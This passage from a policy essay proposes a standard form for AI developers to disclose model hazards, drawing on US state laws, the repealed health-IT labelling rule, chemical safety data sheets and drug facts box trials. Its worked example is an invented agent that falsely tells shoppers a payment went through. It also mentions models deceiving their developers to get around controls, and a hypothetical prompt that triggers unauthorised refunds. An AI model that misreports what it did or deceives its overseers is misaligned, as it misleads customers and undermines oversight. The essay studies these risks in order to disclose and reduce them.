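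Documentation also affects the contract between developer and deployer. The act voids clauses that make one company cover liability for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. It makes an exception for the developer if the deployer went beyond the intended use, but only if the developer supplied the required documentation, which gives developers who want this protection a financial reason to supply it.

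The rule also encourages developers to describe intended uses narrowly, which can help deployers see which uses the developer is prepared to vouch for. A developer could try to abuse the rule by listing a few safe uses while its sales staff suggest others, but marketed uses count as well as documented ones.

Enforcement may be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duty, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A retailer that never receives the documents can complain to the attorney general, but the act gives it no new right to sue.

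### Labels for predictive tools in health records

Hospitals have had a more detailed right to information, but it ends on 28 December 2026. Many electronic health-record products include predictive tools, such as alerts for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these products. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

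ONC used this leverage in its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, to require facts about each predictive tool supplied with a certified product. The rule required 31 of these "source attributes", according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on the health-care blog Nonalgorithmic. Users had to be able to see them in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

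The idea predates the rule. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published a one-page label called Model Facts, using Duke's sepsis tool as the example. The table compares the label's contents with the main groups of source attributes.

| What certified products had to show | Duke's label for its sepsis tool |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Duke's health innovation institute built it |
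| Intended use and patients | Estimates the chance that an adult in Duke's emergency department will develop sepsis within four hours; not a diagnosis |
| Known risks and limits | Do not use it in intensive care without further evaluation |
| Data it learned from | Records from Duke University Hospital |
| Validation and performance | Accuracy on Duke's patients, with advice to test the tool locally before using it elsewhere |
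| Maintenance and monitoring | Stop using it if clinical staff doubt its usefulness or the underlying data change substantially |

Duke's label is short, but a hospital could act on most of it. Staff can learn from the entry on intensive care what not to do there, and from the last entry when to stop using the tool. Drug labels often include similar instructions on when to stop a medicine.

Under HTI-1, a health-record company that offered another firm's predictive tool as part of its certified product also had to include the source attributes for that tool, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. Colorado's act has no equivalent requirement for hiring software that contains another firm's language model.

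### Why the government removed the requirement

In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, ONC (2025) proposed to abolish them. It gave several reasons:

- **Use:** Software developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background for the information. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a single attribute.
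- **Benefits:** ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now found no evidence that transparency had improved how hospitals chose or used AI.
- **Fairness between companies:** The rule covered certified health-record products but not similar tools from other technology companies.
- **Policy:** President Trump had revoked an earlier order on AI safety and told agencies to remove barriers to AI development.

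ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October 2026. The rule also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the expected savings, but the $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not just the labels. The rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record companies, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

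The evidence that nobody used the labels is thin. Products with source attributes reached hospitals from the beginning of 2025, so ONC had less than a year of experience when it made its proposal. The report that clinicians lacked time came from a letter by the EHR Association, whose members bore the cost of the rule. ONC also did not cite how often users had opened the information, although it had usage figures for another feature in the same proposal. Customers of Epic, a large health-record company, had used that feature to reconcile 66 million medications.

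The lack of public evidence doesn't help the case for keeping the labels, because if they had led hospitals to reject many bad tools, someone would probably have reported an example. But it doesn't show that hospitals ignored the labels.

Most people who commented on the proposal opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. This is plausible, because such a team can read a label before the tool goes live, and the drug studies found that warnings affect new users more than existing ones. It would also help explain the lack of public evidence, since hospitals rarely publish their purchasing decisions. However, nobody seems to have asked these teams whether they read the labels.

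Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Colorado's new act, which starts four days after the federal requirement ends, will do little to fill the gap because it largely exempts health-care providers, the companies that serve them, and medical devices under FDA oversight.

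A customer can also learn about a tool by recording its results in use, which a label written before launch cannot include. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong about those requests, because it may have passed all doubtful cases to the clinicians.

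### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use those models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

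| Document | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | The public |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments | The public |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company (large developers) | Catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
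| Critical incident report | What happened and why it qualifies | The same office, within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Deployers do not receive any of these documents directly. They can read the public ones, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and they don't have to tell deployers that a report exists. The model report is due at release, so discovering a hazard three months later does not by itself require a new one.

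The threshold excludes nearly everything the retailer needs to know. If its agent falsely closed 3,000 complaints a year and each shopper lost $100, the total would be $300,000. The law treats deception as a critical incident only if a model deceives its own developer, not shoppers, to get around controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

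New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report any serious incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. This deadline is shorter than California's usual one, but developers still report to the state, not to the businesses that run the model.

This design is defensible because lawmakers wanted to prevent disasters, and a state emergency office can respond to a threatened cyberattack in ways that a furniture shop cannot. A narrow law also costs less to follow and is easier to enforce. However, a deployer that hears its supplier complies with a strict AI safety law may wrongly assume that the supplier must report any serious problem to its customers.

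### The White House Accord

The newest federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. AI companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

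None of these announced steps requires developers to tell customers anything. The standards could still create such a requirement, because a company's internal controls might sensibly cover what it does with a safety finding. An auditor could then pick ten findings from the past year and check whether and when each affected customer was told. Without such a standard, an auditor could approve a company's controls even if the company never shared its findings with anyone outside.

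## What a standard disclosure form could contain

EU and Colorado rules allow a developer to describe a hazard without saying what triggers it or how often it occurs. A standard form could require both details and have every developer answer the same questions in the same order. Several groups have drafted forms for AI, and chemical suppliers have used a standard form for decades.

### Five existing forms

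| Form | Purpose | What the retailer could use | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety card for open-weight models | Show where a downloaded model came from and how it behaves | Models that influenced this one; areas the developer did not test | Set fields for hazards that arise with honest users |
| Health AI model card | Help hospitals choose and oversee a finished tool | Uses to avoid, warnings, a contact | The rate of each failure |
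| Hazard-aware system card | Record hazards and fixes across versions | Numbered hazards, a probability for each, a change log | A margin of error |
| STREAM | Let outsiders judge tests of dangerous capabilities | Exact version, active safeguards, number of runs, uncertainty | Advice on what to do |
| Safety data sheet | Help businesses handle a chemical safely | A fixed order and a duty to supply it | Anything specific to software |

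In their safety card, Chae and colleagues put a model's ancestry ahead of its benchmark scores, which are optional, and replace general principles such as fairness with observed behaviour. The developer records how the model responded to five kinds of harmful request, including role-play and requests that escalate over several messages. All five involve a user who wants something harmful. A finding that the furniture retailer's agent lied to an honest shopper about a payment would instead go in an open box for known failure modes. Another box is for anything the developer did not test, so the retailer could tell a clean result from a missing test.

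The Coalition for Health AI drafted its card with a working group from Mayo Clinic, Duke, Amazon, Microsoft and others. CHAI (2024) intended it to support compliance with HTI-1, the expiring federal labelling rule. The card describes a health tool in its setting, not a general-purpose model. Developers should issue a new card when they discover a risk, change the directions for use, see a significant change in key metrics, or replace the underlying model. The blank form, CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024), has a separate section for warnings, but the instructions place "all known risks" under two headings, so a hospital has to check both.

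*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposed the hazard-aware system card, which gives each hazard a permanent number. In its invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens a filter and the chatbot's standing instructions, and the change log for version 1.3 lists both changes next to hazard ASH-2025-0142. Software can read the card, so a company could automatically block any release with an unresolved hazard. Until a central body issues the numbers, each developer would assign its own, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that this could cause overlaps and confusion.

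STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. For example, no developer printed a sample question or specified what result would have disproved its conclusion. The scoring was partly subjective, although two analysts scored most of the tests independently and the companies could object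 to the scores.

Reed and colleagues also found a case where the test format changed the result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but not that the easier format might hide an improvement.

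### How accurate chemical safety data sheets are

Chemical suppliers in Europe must give their business customers a 16-section safety data sheet that covers a chemical's hazards and how to handle, store, use and dispose of it. This requirement is the closest existing model for a duty to pass hazard information along a supply chain. The law has been much more effective at getting the sheets delivered than at making them accurate.

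In 2023, inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets for the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Textination's *Compliance of safety data sheets* (2024) reprints the results. Suppliers had provided the sheet in 96% of the cases that required one, but 35% of the inspected sheets broke the rules, and 27% had poor data, such as incorrect information on hazards or ingredients. An earlier project also found that companies had systems for passing on safety information but that the quality of the information needed to improve significantly, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* (2018).

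The table adds figures from slides by the Society for Chemical Hazard Communication, SCHC's *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*.

| Results published | What inspectors checked | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Language and the 16 sections | 17% of 7,049 sheets |
| 2013 | Language and the 16 sections | 52% |
| 2019 | Data in six of the sections | 33% of 3,134 sheets |
| 2024 | New requirements and data quality | 35% of more than 2,500 sheets |

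ECHA believes that compliance has improved, but these percentages cannot confirm it because the inspectors checked different things. It is also unclear what the 52% measures. SCHC gives it as a share of sheets, while ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* gives it as the share of companies that submitted a non-compliant sheet. Somebody may have changed the unit while summarising.

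Some errors concern the most serious hazards. BlueGreen Alliance's *The Study*, by an advocacy group, used software to check 655 sheets for 34 chemicals. At least three authorities had classified each chemical as hazardous in the same way. The hazard warnings were inaccurate on 30% of the sheets, and 15% of the 512 sheets for substances that cause cancer did not mention cancer in the hazard section. One sheet for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, listed only irritation of the skin, eyes and airways. The group chose widely used chemicals with well-established hazards, which suppliers have the least excuse for getting wrong, so the 30% may not apply to chemicals in general.

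Even an accurate sheet may not help the people who handle the chemical. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008) reviewed 24 studies and found that workplaces underused the sheets and that workers struggled with their complex language and poor layout. Ho (2024) still describes many sheets as dense and technical. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, considered a standard format as one remedy in *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace*. Europe's experience suggests that a standard format makes missing sections easy to spot but does little about wrong entries.

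Errors also pass down the supply chain. ECHA's *44% of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* urges companies to classify mixtures correctly so that wrong information does not spread into data sheets and labels. If an AI form included text for deployers to copy, errors in it would spread the same way, so developers would need to send corrections to everyone who received the original.

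### The drug facts box trials

Medicine provides better evidence that a short form can change decisions. Schwartz and Woloshin, the doctors who found that important facts never reached drug labels, designed a one-page alternative called the drug facts box. Its main part is a table comparing what happened to people who took the drug and people who did not, including both benefits and side effects.

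In 2009 they and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box. Participants were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. In the heartburn trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two drugs, one of which clearly worked better. The advertisements used real data but invented names. According to Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, 109 people also received a drug facts box for each drug, and the other 122 received the standard summary of risks and side effects. The other trial had 219 participants and covered two heart drugs.

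| Result | With the box | With the standard summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew how much a heart drug reduced the risk of heart attack | 72% | 9% |

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports the share who chose the better drug, and the other two results are from Wiencke. In the heart trial, 65% of the people without the box overestimated the drug's benefit at least tenfold.

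These are large effects, but the standard material had almost no figures on how well the drugs worked. The trials therefore show that a table of figures works better than almost none, but not how much of the benefit came from the numbers and how much from the layout. Participants also made their choices on paper, and those choices had no consequences for them. Schwartz and Woloshin had a financial interest in the result, because by 2013 they owned shares in a company they had founded, and they declared this.

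Two later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested details of the box. Percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. A brief explanation that new drugs have a less certain safety record raised the share of people who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. Readers can therefore use a statement of uncertainty if it is short and relevant to their choice. Despite this evidence, the FDA said it needed at least another three to five years to decide whether to adopt the box.

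Nobody has run a comparable trial with engineers and AI hazards. One would be fairly simple to run. Half the engineers would get a system card and the other half a one-page form, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the instruction or permission they needed to change. A couple of hundred engineers would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the heartburn trial.

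### The fields

The proposed form below borrows from all these sources. It has 11 fields, only slightly more than the nine rows of a drug facts box used in an earlier test. People answered four out of five questions about that box correctly on average.

| Field | What the developer writes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model version and release date | A finding may not hold for the next version |
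| Gravest hazards | One page, gravest first | Many readers will not get further |
| Trigger | Conditions under which the behaviour appeared | The deployer can look for them in its own system |
| Rate | Number of events and test runs, with and without the trigger | "Rare" means different things to different readers |
| Tested configuration | Instructions, tools, active safeguards and one sample run | A change in the set-up can change the result |
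| Required action | A step the deployer can carry out and check | "Supervise closely" is too vague to follow |
| Rate after the action | Result of the same test with the action in place | The deployer can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error, and what the developer did not test | A blank could otherwise mean "safe" or "unknown" |
| Change log | Dated changes, with a permanent number for each hazard | Existing customers can see what is new |
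| Contact | Where to send questions and report failures | Deployers will see failures that the tests missed |
| Text to pass on | Wording for the next business and for users | Retelling tends to lose the conditions |

The list of gravest hazards needs an entry rule, or some developers will list everything and others nothing. A hazard could go on the list if it meets three conditions:

1. It could seriously harm users, the deployer or others in a use that the developer permits.
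2. The developer has reasonable evidence that the model behaves this way, for example because the behaviour recurs in repeated tests. The developer need not know why.
3. A deployer could reduce the harm, or might choose a different model because of it.

The threshold for evidence comes from the drug label. The third condition keeps out warnings that nobody can use, such as a general reminder that models make mistakes. Developers would still disagree about what counts as serious, so a standards body would have to publish examples.

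The form should also include a rule for when to remove a hazard. Suppose a developer repeats a 400-run test on a new version of its model and the hazard never occurs. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the old rate was 3%, this is good evidence that the hazard has become less frequent, but not that it has gone. The developer should keep the hazard on the form, with an updated rate, until a larger test brings the upper limit on that rate down to a level set in advance.

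Developers will probably leave the rate after the action blank more often than any other field, since it requires a second round of tests. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for results under alternative conditions, so the idea is not new. A developer that has not run the tests should write "not measured". The advice may still be sensible, but the deployer would know to check it.

The text to pass on should come in two lengths, the whole entry for the next business in the chain and a sentence or two for users. Chae and colleagues do not want anyone who modifies a model to copy the original safety card word for word. This makes sense for claims of safety, but hazard warnings should keep their original wording and be marked as not retested.

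### An entry for an invented model

No model called Alder 2.3 exists, and every figure in this entry is fictional.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Alder 2.3, released 3 November 2026 |
| Hazard | ALD-2026-004: tells customers that a payment went through when it did not |
| Trigger | The payment system fails to respond in time |
| Rate | 12 of 400 runs with this failure (3%); 0 of 20,000 runs without it |
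| Tested configuration | Customer-service instructions, order and payment tools, standard safeguards on, simulated customers |
| Required action | Block any message that confirms a payment unless the payment system has returned a transaction number |
| Rate after the action | 1 of 400 runs with this failure (0.25%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2% before the action, 0.04% to 1.4% after it; tested only in English |
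| Change log | 10 November: hazard added. 24 November: rate after the action added |
| Contact | Safety desk, with a reply within two working days |
| Text to pass on | "If a payment is delayed, this assistant may wrongly tell you that it went through. Check your account." |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when events are few:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

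Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval is 1.7% to 5.2%.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 50,000 tasks a month. Its logs show that the payment system fails to respond in time in one task out of 1,000. The retailer can then estimate how often the problem will occur:

events = tasks × share that meets the trigger × rate under the trigger

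This gives 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 1.5 events a month, with a range of 0.9 to 2.6. The chance of no events in a given month is still about 22%, so a quiet first month would not mean that the retailer is safe. With the required action in place, the retailer should expect about 1.5 events a year instead of 1.5 a month, although the range is wide (0.3 to 8.4).

The range reflects only chance variation in the 400 runs with the trigger. It holds only if the tests resemble the retailer's shop and the behaviour never occurs without the trigger. Checking the second condition takes many runs, because 49,950 of the 50,000 monthly tasks do not meet the trigger. Even with no events in 20,000 runs without the trigger, the upper limit is about 0.02%, or almost ten more events a month. After only 400 such runs, also with no events, the upper limit would be about 475 a month.

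### If the developer leaves out the trigger

The same test results can lead the retailer to very different estimates, depending on how the developer reports them.

| What the developer reports | The retailer's estimate per month |
|---|---|
| 3% of runs in which the payment system failed to respond | 1.5 |
| 3% of test runs | 1,500 |
| 12 of 20,400 test runs | 29 |
| "Rare" | None possible |

The retailer would probably drop the model if given an estimate of 1,500 false confirmations a month, with a range of about 860 to 2,600. The true figure is a thousand times lower, and an engineer can reduce it further with one filter.

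The figure of 29 comes from pooling the runs with and without the trigger. It is about 20 times too high because the payment system failed in 2% of the developer's tests but in only 0.1% of the retailer's tasks. The same pooled rate would be too low for a business whose old payment system failed in 10% of tasks. That business should expect 150 events a month, but the pooled rate would still predict 29.

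Knowing the trigger also gives the retailer a remedy that the developer did not list. If the retailer halves the number of payment failures, it also halves the number of false confirmations, without changing the model or its instructions.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have argued that mandated disclosure costs money and rarely informs anyone. In 2011 they also warned that it widens the gap between more and less educated people, since the educated make better use of it.

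Data sheets go to businesses, many of them with trained safety staff, yet they still have inaccurate entries and too few people read them. This weakens Chae and colleagues' reply that model cards have more skilled readers than consumer notices do. The concern about inequality also applies to businesses. A hospital with its own evaluation team could use a 100-page system card, but a company of two programmers probably could not.

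The drug facts box is better evidence against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, because ordinary consumers made much better choices with one page of figures. This suggests that other disclosures failed at least partly because they were poorly designed. A short form should also help small deployers most, because large ones can already read the long documents or ask the developer for a briefing.

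Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A leading company may easily afford twenty thousand control runs, but a university group that releases a model for free may not. The form should require developers to report what they know and state what they have not measured, without requiring every test. This would limit the advantage of large companies, though a form full of "not measured" would still look bad beside a competitor's.

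On balance, the objection is a good reason to test the form before making it compulsory, and to limit it to one page per hazard. It is a weaker reason not to introduce the form at all, because developers already write long reports that don't meet deployers' needs.

### Developers that report on themselves

A developer that fills in its own form can leave out a hazard, choose a favorable test or describe the trigger too narrowly. McCaslin and colleagues cite much worse conduct in other industries, where Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

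Chae and colleagues think selective reporting becomes harder when the safety card, the usage policy and the licence have to agree. This is not very convincing, since the same developer writes all three and can leave the same hazard out of each. They also suggest outside audits, checks by hosting platforms and independent tests by the wider community, which are better ideas.

The proposed form would make such checks easier because it gives outsiders what they need to repeat a test. Suppose an auditor runs the invented payment test 400 times and sees 30 false confirmations. That is a rate of 7.5%, with an interval of 5.3% to 10.5%, which does not overlap with the developer's interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. Chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, so the developer would have to account for it. A deployer could run a smaller version of the same test on its own agent.

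Repeating a reported test does not reveal a hazard that the developer left out. To find one, an auditor would need access to the developer's internal test records, or deployers would have to report the failures they see. Deployers could send these reports to the contact named on the form, but the developer could ignore them, so a copy should also go to a body such as an industry group or a regulator. Penalties may also be necessary. European inspectors mostly gave written advice about faulty data sheets, but they also issued orders and fines and filed some criminal complaints.

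### Details that help attackers

A precise description of a trigger can also serve as instructions for causing harm. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend publishing a system's design, test methods and high-level hazards, while sharing exact attack methods only through trusted channels. They compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny helped people find and fix flaws faster. The comparison is limited because a programmer can often repair a software flaw in days, while changing a model's behaviour may take much longer.

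Developers could divide the information between three tiers.

| Tier | What belongs there | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Behaviour, rate, required action, and any trigger that an attacker could not exploit | Reaches every deployer, including those the developer does not know | Attackers read it too |
| Deployers only | Exact wording of an attack, and how to test a defence against it | Reaches the people who can change the product | With thousands of customers, it will probably leak |
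| Government only | Methods that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks | The smallest audience | Officials cannot change a deployer's instructions |

How much of an entry can be public depends on whether someone could trigger the behaviour on purpose and gain from it. A shopper gains nothing from a false message that a payment went through, so the whole invented entry can be public. If shoppers could get a refund without returning the sofa by pasting a certain sentence into the chat, the public entry could omit that sentence and read: "Some customer messages can cause unauthorised refunds. Require staff approval for refunds above $50." Deployers would also receive the sentence so they could test their filters.

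For the government-only tier, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute. The public report would include a statement from that body, so a deployer would know that a qualified outsider had seen the evidence, but not what the evidence was. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends a similar split for models that developers use themselves, in which the public gets high-level summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive details. It also suggests releasing some information to the public after a short delay.

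Developers have an incentive to overuse the restricted tiers, because an embarrassing finding attracts less attention there. Each restriction should therefore come with a stated reason and an expiry date. The public entry should always include the required action, since a deployer can, for example, cap refunds without knowing the prompt that triggers them.

The deployer-only tier barely works for open-weight models, because the developer can't reach every deployer or fix copies that people have already downloaded. A secret attack method may therefore keep working for years. For these models, the developer would often have to choose between publishing the details and giving them only to the government.
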